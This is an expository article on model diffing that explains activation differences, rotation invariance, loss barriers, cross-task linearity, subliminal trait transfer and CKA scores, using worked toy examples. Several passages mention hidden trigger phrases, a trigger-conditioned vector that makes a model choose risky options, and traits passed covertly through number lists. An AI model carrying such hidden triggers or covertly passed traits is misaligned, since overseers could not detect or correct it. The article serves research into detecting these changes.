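# Activation differences between fine-tuned models: when they show what fine-tuning changed

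## What an activation difference is and how it can mislead

An activation difference is the result of running the same text through two neural networks and subtracting one network's internal numbers from the other's. Usually the two networks are a language model before and after extra training, and researchers hope the subtraction cancels what they share and leaves only what the training changed. The practice is part of model diffing, the study of how a model's internals differ between two versions. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user or gaming a reward, arise when developers train an existing model further.

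Some diffing methods compare the two models' weights instead, and according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), no earlier work had directly compared the two approaches. Activations have the advantage of showing what a model does with a particular text, but they can also mislead in a way that takes some terminology to explain.

### The residual stream, fine-tuning and the pairs people compare

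Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention module, which mostly moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Neither one overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out normalisation, one layer does this:

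h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, and here that nearly always means the contents of the residual stream.

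Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The popular cheaper method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx where it used to compute Wx. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. B starts at zero, so at the first training step the copy computes exactly what the original computes. (The same is true of full fine-tuning, which also starts from the original's weights.)

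People subtract activations for three kinds of pair:

- a base model and its fine-tuned copy, where "base model" means whatever the copy started from, even if that was already a chat model;
- two sibling models, that is, two copies fine-tuned separately from one base model;
- two models trained independently from different random starting weights.

For any of these, call the models A and B, and let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be their activations at the same layer and the same token of the same text x. The activation difference is

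d(x) = h_B(x) − h_A(x).

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) averages this difference over 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, with A as the base model and B as the fine-tuned copy. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) uses the same definition and adds a measure of the difference's size. It rescales all activations to a common length, takes the squared distance between the two models' activations, and divides by the typical squared spread of the base model's activations across neutral prompts. A score of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the activation, and a score of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as a change of prompt would.

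To compute an activation difference, we subtract one model's activations from the other's, coordinate by coordinate. This makes sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in both models, and the definition doesn't guarantee that.

### Two models that agree on everything and still differ

In a very small model, an activation might have only two numbers. On some text, model A's activation is (3, 1). The model's next step multiplies these numbers by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

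Model B is model A with everything rotated by 90 degrees, which sends a point (a, b) to (−b, a). The activation becomes (−1, 3) and the weights become (1, 2), so the output is still −1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 5. B has the same output as A on every input, because the output depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both vectors together doesn't change these.

The activation difference, however, is (−1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−4, 2). Its length is about 4.5, greater than the original activation's length of about 3.2, even though the model's function has not changed. Applying A's weights to (−4, 2) gives −10, which looks like strong evidence that training pushed the output down from 5 to −5. The scale of Blasi Núñez and colleagues doesn't prevent this kind of error either. A full-size model whose activations had all turned by 90 degrees would score at least 2, twice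 the level of an ordinary change of prompt, even if every output stayed the same.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that one can rotate the residual stream of a real transformer, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) later proved this as a theorem in *SliceGPT* so that they could compress models by rotating them and then cutting off the least useful coordinates. To rotate a model, one multiplies the embedding matrix (which produces the first vectors) and every other matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q, then undoes Q in every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one, which produces the output. *ARO* (2026) stresses that every layer must use the same rotation, because all the layers add into one stream.

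Whether a rotated model stays equivalent to the original depends on the normalisation step between layers. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common kinds, divides a vector by its overall size. Rotation doesn't change the size, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation generally moves this direction, so rotating before LayerNorm generally gives a different result from rotating after it. But the subtraction is linear, so Ashkboos and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring matrices and get an equivalent RMSNorm model, which can be rotated freely. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the learned scale factors many models apply to each coordinate can be folded in the same way.

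Rotation is one of several rewrites that leave a transformer's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists others. One can reorder the hidden units inside an MLP if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. One can reorder the attention heads, since the model sums their outputs. Within a head, one can apply any invertible map to the queries and undo it in the keys. These rewrites leave the residual stream unchanged, so they can affect differences in hidden units or keys but not differences in the residual stream. For the residual stream, the rewrite to worry about is rotation or reflection, which also preserves the function.

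Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They applied a random rotation to all the matrices of a trained 200-million-parameter model with an RMSNorm-like normaliser, then measured the loss again. The loss barely moved from its baseline of about 3.02. Retraining the model from a different random seed changes the loss far more.

The same work also reports that a few coordinates in trained models carry enormous values, which should not happen if coordinates were arbitrary in practice as well as in theory. The main suspected cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model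 as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Training with Adam therefore favors some coordinate systems, but this helps less than it might seem to when comparing two independently trained models. Adam treats all coordinates alike, and reordering them is one of the permitted rewrites, so nothing ties coordinate 7 of one model to coordinate 7 of the other. Theus and colleagues had to search for a suitable rotation and reordering before they could connect two independently trained GPT-2 models by a straight line of low loss (linear mode connectivity).

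A fine-tuned copy's activations are much safer to compare, because the copy starts out with its base model's coordinates and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to change them. This is reason for optimism about the first two kinds of pair, but not proof. Barez and colleagues warn that the directions that represent particular features can rotate during fine-tuning.

### The mean shift and the input-dependent part

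Suppose the coordinates do match. The difference d(x) still varies from text to text, and it helps to split it. Let m be the average of d(x) over a set of texts. Then

average of |d|² = |m|² + average of |d − m|².

This follows from splitting each d into the mean shift m and an input-dependent remainder, d − m. Squaring d gives |m|², the squared remainder, and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the remainders do, by the definition of m.

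Here is an invented example with a model fine-tuned on recipes, again in two dimensions:

| Text | d | \|d\|² | d − m | \|d − m\|² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late. | (2, 0) | 4 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| She sold her car. | (2, 0) | 4 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Whisk the egg whites. | (2, 3) | 13 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Average | (2, 1) | 7 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The mean shift is (2, 1), with squared length 5, and adding the input-dependent part, 2, gives the total of 7. Fine-tuning moved every text by 2 along the first coordinate but moved only the recipe along the second. Averaging spreads the recipe's movement across all three texts, so none of them has the difference (2, 1). The mean shift therefore depends on the chosen texts as well as the two models. If only one text in a hundred were a recipe, the mean shift would be (2, 0.03), and the input-dependent part would supply about 0.09 of a total of 4.09.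 A change that appears only on rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase, can nearly disappear from both the mean shift and the input-dependent part.

The split also doesn't detect mismatched coordinates. In the 90-degree example, d(x) is the rotated activation minus the original, so the average of d(x) is the rotated average minus the original average. This mean shift is large whenever the average activation is large.

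Some real fine-tunes come close to a pure mean shift. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on the MLP of a single layer of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as always choosing the safe option. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs among these 40 vectors lay along almost the same line, regardless of the text. The comparison ignored sign, so some vectors may have pointed in opposite directions.

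Splitting an activation difference into a mean shift and an input-dependent part does not reliably separate "always on" behaviour from conditional behaviour. A constant vector added at a layer's output shifts all inputs equally at that point. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows that a constant change to a bias inside the attention module has effects that vary with the input, because the change is multiplied by the input's own queries. Wang and colleagues also found that one fixed vector, added at the last token regardless of the prompt, could make a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, because later attention layers made the vector's effect depend on the trigger.

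### Three separate questions

Someone who has computed an activation difference and wants to say what training changed needs answers to three questions:

1. Are the coordinates shared?
2. Is the difference larger than chance would produce?
3. Does the difference affect behaviour?

Similar answers from two models don't show that the models share coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that models with the same outputs may have very different activations. If their outputs differ, however, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

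Activation differences also depend on chance, because no two training runs come out the same, even on identical data. Wang and colleagues also directly trained steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Five runs on the same task with different random seeds produced vectors with low similarity to one another. A careful description of the direction from only one of those runs could therefore mostly describe the effect of the seed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compare the difference with the spread between prompts, which measures its size but not whether another run would reproduce it. Testing that requires more runs and preferably a matched control, which is a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the property of interest.

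The most noticeable activation difference may not be the one that changed the model's behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on questions like "What month is four months after June?" Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 71.9%. Earlier research had found that the model does such sums using numbers laid out on circles in activation space, and these circles were visibly cleaner after fine-tuning. But copying the cleaner circles into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

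Interventions like this one are the best evidence available on behaviour, and they still can't stand in for an answer about coordinates. Go back to the two-number models and add the difference (−4, 2) to model A's activation. A's output drops from 5 to −5, a dramatic effect, from a vector that separates two models which have never disagreed about anything. (Adding it to model B happens to do nothing, because (−4, 2) is at right angles to B's weights. With most other numbers it would have changed B's output too.)

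## Why copies of one base model can share coordinates

A fine-tuned copy starts with its base model's coordinates, but training could still change them. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by averaging the weights of two models and checking whether the averaged model still works. It usually does when both are copies of one base model, but it is less clear that this makes their activations safe to subtract.

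### The loss barrier

Take two models with the same architecture, with weights θ_A and θ_B. Mixing them gives a model with weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, and as λ goes from 0 to 1 these mixtures run in a straight line from A to B. If L is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the loss barrier is

barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

The term in square brackets mixes the two endpoint losses in the same proportions. Suppose those losses are 0.30 and 0.34, and the gap is widest at the midpoint, where their mixture is 0.32. If the midpoint model has a loss of 0.33, the barrier is 0.01 and the two models count as linearly connected. A midpoint loss of 2.10 would instead give a barrier of 1.78, and the averaged model would perform far worse than either endpoint.

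This version of the formula appears in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025). *BUMP* (2026) gives an older one, from Frankle and colleagues (2020), which subtracts the plain average of the endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line. The older formula is meant for endpoints with about the same loss. When their losses differ, it can give a positive barrier just because one endpoint has a higher loss than the other. In the first example, it gives 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.02 because B has the highest loss on the line.

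A barrier is evidence about coordinates because averaging two models works only if corresponding weights have the same function in both. In the two-number example, averaging model A with its rotated twin gives an activation of (1, 2) and weights of (1.5, 0.5), so the output is 2.5, although each model alone outputs 5. In a deep network, errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

Loss usually rises sharply along the straight line between two independently trained networks. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight path of low loss typically requires either shared early training or a reordering of one network's units to match the other's. Frankle and colleagues showed the effect of shared training by training one network for a while, copying it, and training the two copies separately from then on. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized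 Neural Networks* (2025) repeats this experiment with image classifiers and finds that the later the split, the lower the loss along the line between the copies. The split doesn't have to come very late, as networks seem to settle into one region of weight space well before they finish training.

Fine-tuning copies of one model amounts to splitting a training run very late. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of a network that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches, and trained other networks on the same data from random weights. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch, even when those two had started from the same random weights. So the shared starting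 point had to be a network that was already trained.

Two fine-tuned copies also ended up closer together in weight space than two networks trained from scratch. On clip art, the distances were 178 and 822 units, respectively. On X-rays the difference was much smaller, with distances of 200 and 255.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. On X-rays, two fine-tuned copies scored 0.82 in the first of the network's four main stages and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from scratch scored below 0.01 in the first stage and 0.04 in the last. A fine-tuned copy and its base scored 0.46 in the first stage but only 0.05 in the last, about the same as the networks trained from scratch. By this measure, two fine-tuned copies can be in the same low-loss region and resemble each other even though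 both have moved far from their base.

### Averaged weights and averaged features

The loss compresses everything a model does into one number. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at the activations themselves. They took pairs of sibling models, averaged the weights, and found that the averaged model's activations were often close to the average of the two siblings' activations, at every layer:

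h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B), for α between 0 and 1.

If two siblings have activations (3.2, 1.0) and (3.0, 1.4) on the same input, a model with their averaged weights should have an activation of about (3.1, 1.2). Zhou and colleagues call this cross-task linearity because it held even for siblings fine-tuned on different tasks.

To see why it might hold, let θ_0 be the base model's weights, and let τ_A = θ_A − θ_0 and τ_B = θ_B − θ_0 be the changes that fine-tuning made. For small changes,

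h(θ_0 + τ) ≈ h(θ_0) + Jτ,

where J is a matrix of derivatives. It records how far each coordinate of the activation moves when each weight changes a little. Both siblings have the same J, because both started at θ_0. The averaged model's weights have changed by ½τ_A + ½τ_B, so its activation is about h(θ_0) + ½Jτ_A + ½Jτ_B, which is the average of the siblings' activations.

The same expansion would let us add and subtract activation differences. Sibling A's activations differ from the base model's by d_A ≈ Jτ_A, and sibling B's differ by d_B ≈ Jτ_B. A model that received both weight changes would differ from the base by about d_A + d_B, and a model that received A's change in reverse would differ by about −d_A. The difference between the siblings is d_B − d_A ≈ J(τ_B − τ_A), so any weight change that the two fine-tuning runs share cancels. The expansion therefore gives a reason to think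 that the difference between the siblings' activations corresponds to a difference in their training.

How good the approximation is depends on what the expansion leaves out. Zhou and colleagues proved that, apart from higher-order terms, the error is at most

½ α(1 − α) λ_max |θ_A − θ_B|²,

where λ_max bounds how sharply the network's function curves. Doubling the distance between the siblings quadruples this limit. The derivation can't carry the whole weight of the claim, though. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found in 2023 that if you replace a fine-tuned model with its first-order expansion around the base, it performs worse than the real one.

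The best evidence comes from experiments on task arithmetic, a method that Ilharco and colleagues introduced. They subtracted a base model's weights from a fine-tuned copy's to get a "task vector". Adding two task vectors to the base produced a model that could do both tasks, and subtracting one made the model worse at that task. Zhou and colleagues ran similar experiments on activations. About three-quarters of the way through a vision transformer, they replaced the base model's activations with the average of two fine-tuned copies' activations, and the base model's remaining layers then did well on both copies' tasks. When they used only one copy's activations, the remaining layers did well on only one task. In a larger model, they subtracted one copy's activation difference from the base model's activations. The more they subtracted, the worse the model did on that copy's task, while its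 accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

In both experiments, the base model's later layers used the new activations without any learned translation. That would be hard to explain if the copies had very different coordinates.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the linearity directly in small image networks, vision transformers and T5 (an older language model from Google). They compared the activations of a model with averaged weights to the average of the fine-tuned models' activations. The two had matching lengths and a cosine similarity close to 1, higher than the similarity between the fine-tuned models' own activations. Longer pretraining strengthened the effect. In a small image network, fine-tuning for twenty epochs instead of one made little difference, as did the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks. Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work.

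Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyMerge*, later checked the property on a vision transformer because their model-merging method relied on it. They mixed a copy fine-tuned to recognise scenes with each of seven other copies and compared the merged model's output with the mixture of the two copies' outputs. At the midpoint, the cosine similarity was 0.97 for the copy trained on cars and 0.87 for the one trained on house numbers, with the other five in between. The lowest value for any mixture was 0.85. They conclude that the property holds robustly.

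That seems generous to me for the house numbers, if the goal is to study differences.

A cosine of 0.87 means an angle of about 30 degrees, so the part of the merged output perpendicular to the prediction is roughly half as long as the output itself. High cosines can also be misleading. If an activation has length 100, the activation difference has length 10 and the error has length 5, the cosine is still about 0.999, even though the error is half as large as the difference. A better check would divide the length of the error by the length of the difference.

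### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found evidence of shared structure in an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those lists. The student came to prefer owls too, but generally only if the two shared a base model.

The expansion from the last section helps explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ_0 + τ, so its outputs on the number prompts differ from the base model's by about Jτ (J now describes outputs instead of activations). A student that starts at θ_0 and learns to match those outputs under squared error takes its first step in the direction JᵀJτ. The overlap between this step and τ is τᵀJᵀJτ = |Jτ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's,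 which can also give the student the teacher's love of owls. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the overlap can have either sign.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) tests this condition in small networks, with students that learn from teacher outputs unrelated to the task. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy on the task. Students with different starting weights reached 9.52%, close to the 8.37% of students that had learned nothing from the teacher.

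Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, connected the effect to activation differences. Their teacher was the base model with an instruction such as "You love cats." They compared the shift this instruction caused in the base model's average activation with the mean shift from the base model to the fine-tuned student. The two directions were closely aligned, but the similarity was only about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. Adding the student's mean shift to the base model made it express the trait more often. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values removed more than half of the trait.

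This is good evidence for shared coordinates, at least along one direction. Blank and colleagues measured the first shift entirely inside the base model and the second between two models, so a large change of coordinates would have kept the shifts from matching. Directions transferred less well between unrelated models. Steering OLMo (a model from the Allen Institute for AI) with its own trait directions made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

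A shared base is not strictly necessary, however. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer without one. They used families of small Pythia language models that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each pairing they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did:

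| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student. Some transfer can evidently happen between models whose coordinates have no reason to match, so only strong transfer is good evidence that models share coordinates.

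A failure to transfer is even weaker evidence about whether models share coordinates. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the same system prompt in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the same student, with unchanged weights, mentioned wolves in only 12.9%, near the 8.9% baseline. The effect also vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so that failure may not be general.

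### What a low barrier leaves open

A low barrier rules out large mismatches better than small ones. If we rotate the two-number model by an angle φ and average it with the original, the output shrinks by a factor of cos²(φ/2). This factor is 0.5 at 90 degrees but 0.97 at 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, the averaged model would work almost perfectly, but the activation difference would be 35% as long as the activation, even though both models compute the same function.

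Accuracy is an even weaker test than loss. Halving all of a classifier's output scores doesn't change which score is highest, so even the 90-degree twin could pass this test. Something similar may happen in real networks. Nothing in training would line up the units of independently trained networks, but *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that merging them without reordering units works better the wider they are, until the merged network matches the originals.

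Zhou and colleagues proved that if two models have equal loss and averaging their weights exactly averages their outputs, there is no loss barrier between them, provided the loss is a convex function of the outputs (as the usual cross-entropy loss is). A barrier between two fine-tuned copies with equal loss is therefore a warning that linearity has failed somewhere. The proof doesn't show that a low barrier makes activations average.

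Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee a low loss barrier between two fine-tuned models, even when they learn the same task. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many text classifiers from one pretrained language model. The classifiers fell into clusters, and loss stayed low along the straight line in weight space between two classifiers in the same cluster, but there were barriers between clusters. The clusters also behaved differently on unusual test sentences. One cluster relied mainly on which words appeared, and another on syntax.

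There is less evidence for current language models, but it is mostly encouraging. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the attention modules of Qwen3-4B to solve maths problems. Two runs that differed only in random seed produced weight changes with a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.36, yet the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint between their weights. The runs differed mostly in which inputs the adapters responded to. The main direction in which the adapters wrote their output agreed almost perfectly between runs, at 0.99. Weight changes can therefore look nearly unrelated while their effects on activations have much in common.

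Nikolich and colleagues also report a sharp barrier on the way to a model trained with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, but I would not count it as a barrier.

The loss rises from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, but 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss, so no point on the line has a higher loss than that endpoint. The measure also penalizes the DPO model for writing long solutions before its answer, because it scores how likely the bare answer is immediately after the question. The DPO model solved 93.5% of the test problems, compared with 87% to 88% for the other methods.

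Longer training has a more visible effect. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four Qwen and Llama base models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. The cosine similarity between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's was 0.79 to 0.96. For models trained with reinforcement learning alone, a preliminary run gave at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree or less. A few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine, but a similarity this high makes a substantial general rotation unlikely. This result also fits Mukherjee and colleagues' (2025) finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

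Tsatsos then trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the base models' activations to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, and applied them unchanged to the DeepSeek models and the developers' own chat models. On the main test set, the probes' AUC, a measure of how well they separate the two groups, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. But the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the DeepSeek models, 38 control directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts.

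The probes' success shows that much of the coordinate system stayed the same, but a probe can still work after changes that would distort a subtraction. When a direction turns by 30 degrees, the difference between its old and new versions is about half as long as the direction itself. If a simple turn were the only change, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the DeepSeek models. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn went into directions along which prompts barely vary. Movement in those directions may not affect a probe's results, but an activation difference includes all of it.

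## What similarity scores such as CKA can and cannot show

Probes and averaged weights test for shared coordinates indirectly. Many researchers instead report one number for how alike two sets of activations are, usually CKA. Neyshabur and colleagues used it on their fine-tuned image networks. CKA is designed to ignore which coordinates the two models use, so it is useful for comparing models that never shared coordinates but can't show whether two models' activations are safe to subtract.

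### Linear CKA step by step

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. To compute it, run the same n texts through both models and collect the activations from one layer of each in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. Then:

1. Subtract each column's average from that column.
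2. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n-by-n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which record how similar the texts are to one another in each model.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two tables. (A table's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (|K| |L|) = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

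CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. The expression on the right gives the same number from dot products between columns. Some versions replace the dot product in step 2 with another similarity measure. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the main alternative, and the dot-product version, called linear CKA, is now standard.

The recipe example works here too, once the base model has some activations. The fine-tuned activations below are the base model's plus the differences (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3):

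| Text | Base | Fine-tuned | Base, centred | Fine-tuned, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late. | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| She sold her car. | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| Whisk the egg whites. | (2, 4) | (4, 7) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

The dot products of the centred rows are

K = [2, 0, −2; 0, 2, −2; −2, −2, 4]

L = [5, 3, −8; 3, 5, −8; −8, −8, 16]

with semicolons between rows. The entry-by-entry products add up to 148, and the tables have lengths √40 and √580, so CKA = 148/√23,200 ≈ 0.97. Most people would read that as "almost nothing changed". Yet the typical activation difference here (the root mean square, √7) is about 81% as long as the typical base activation.

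### What CKA ignores

CKA gives exactly 1 if the second model's activations differ from the first's only in these ways:

- **Rotation or reflection.** If Y = XQ for a rotation Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the two tables are identical.
- **Overall scale.** Doubling every activation multiplies L by 4, and dividing by its length removes the 4.
- **A vector added to every activation.** If each row x_i becomes x_i + v, the average row x̄ becomes x̄ + v. The centred row is then (x_i + v) − (x̄ + v) = x_i − x̄, the same as before.

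If two models of the same width score exactly 1, their centred activations differ at most by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. A cosine of 1 means that L is a multiple of K, so the two sets of activations have proportional dot products, and only those transformations keep dot products proportional.

The added vector matters most for model diffing. A pure mean shift of any size leaves CKA at exactly 1, because step 1 removes it. For example, steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations can change its behaviour drastically, but the steered and unsteered models still have a CKA of 1 at that layer on the same texts. The score can fall at later layers, where the vector's effects depend on the input, but a high score still can't rule out a change that would be obvious from averaging the activation difference.

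A high CKA score also doesn't show that two models share coordinates, because rotating one model's activations doesn't change the score. The two-number model and its copy rotated by 90 degrees have a CKA of 1, but the difference between their activations is meaningless.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

In image networks, fine-tuning usually changes the later layers most. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 new images. With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. When the new images showed house numbers instead, the early layers changed more, though the largest extra change was in the second-to-last layer. Random labels changed the network most, leaving its activations more similar to those of the untrained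 network than to those of the pretrained one.

Goerttler and Obermayer also found that early layers change less than later ones when a network trains from scratch. We should therefore expect small changes in early layers from almost any training, and we need a comparison run to show that a particular fine-tune preserved them more than other training would. The pattern also varies with architecture. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet on medical images. They used CKA alongside other tests, such as replacing the pretrained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. They concluded that vision transformers reuse pretrained features mostly in early layers, while convolutional networks reuse them more evenly throughout.

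*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to detect whether a developer had secretly built a language model from someone else's. The researchers ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through Llama-2-7b and other models. At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average CKA of 0.997 with it, and unrelated models scored 0.222. Models with the same architecture but different pretraining data also scored low, so the high scores reflected shared training and not just a shared architecture.

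However, the score did not track the amount of fine-tuning. It was 0.9950 for a copy fine-tuned on 5 million tokens of financial text and 0.9962 for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 700 billion tokens. The score also stayed high when Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90% of Llama-2-7b's parameters, although the pruned models predicted text very badly. High CKA is good evidence that two models have a common origin, but it shows little about what happened to them afterwards.

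These scores also don't show that the copies kept their base model's coordinates. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the coordinates of three models, and each still scored 1.0000 against its original. In a smaller experiment, they trained a classifier on Llama-2-7b's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, then applied it to other models. It was about 80% accurate on fine-tuned copies and about 50% accurate, the chance level, on unrelated models. Like Tsatsos's probes, the classifier would have failed on the copies if their coordinates had been very different.

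REEF did less well when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later tested it on 34 models. In 22 searches for a model's source, REEF ranked the right candidate first 15 times and in the top three 21 times. The right candidate may not always have ranked first because candidates from the same family all score close to 1, so tiny differences decide their order.

*Beyond QA Matching* follows REEF's convention of also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the score. This stops a few huge coordinates from dominating, but a rotation, which linear CKA otherwise ignores, can now lower the score because it mixes the coordinates before the division. Two results labelled "linear CKA" may therefore differ in whether a rotation can affect them.

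### How many texts the score needs

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few input texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that it approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. This happens because the diagonals of K and L hold each input's similarity with itself, which is positive in both tables for any pair of models.

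The size of the bias is easy to work out for pure noise. If X and Y hold independent random numbers, with n texts and p coordinates, the sum of products in step 3 is about np² and each table's squared length is about np² + n²p. The score is then about

np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

With REEF's 200 texts and Llama-2-7b's 4,096 coordinates, that gives 0.95 for two models with nothing in common. Unrelated language models scored much lower because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the effective p far smaller. Some bias probably remained, since the scores of unrelated models kept falling as Zhang and colleagues added texts, and levelled off only after 200 to 300. Image models may need many more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) settled on 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for a version that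 gives more weight to close pairs.

A debiased version of CKA corrects for the diagonal and ranges from −1 to 1. Another safeguard is to shuffle the texts in one of the tables and recompute the CKA, which shows what score chance alone would produce.

### When the score and the model's function disagree

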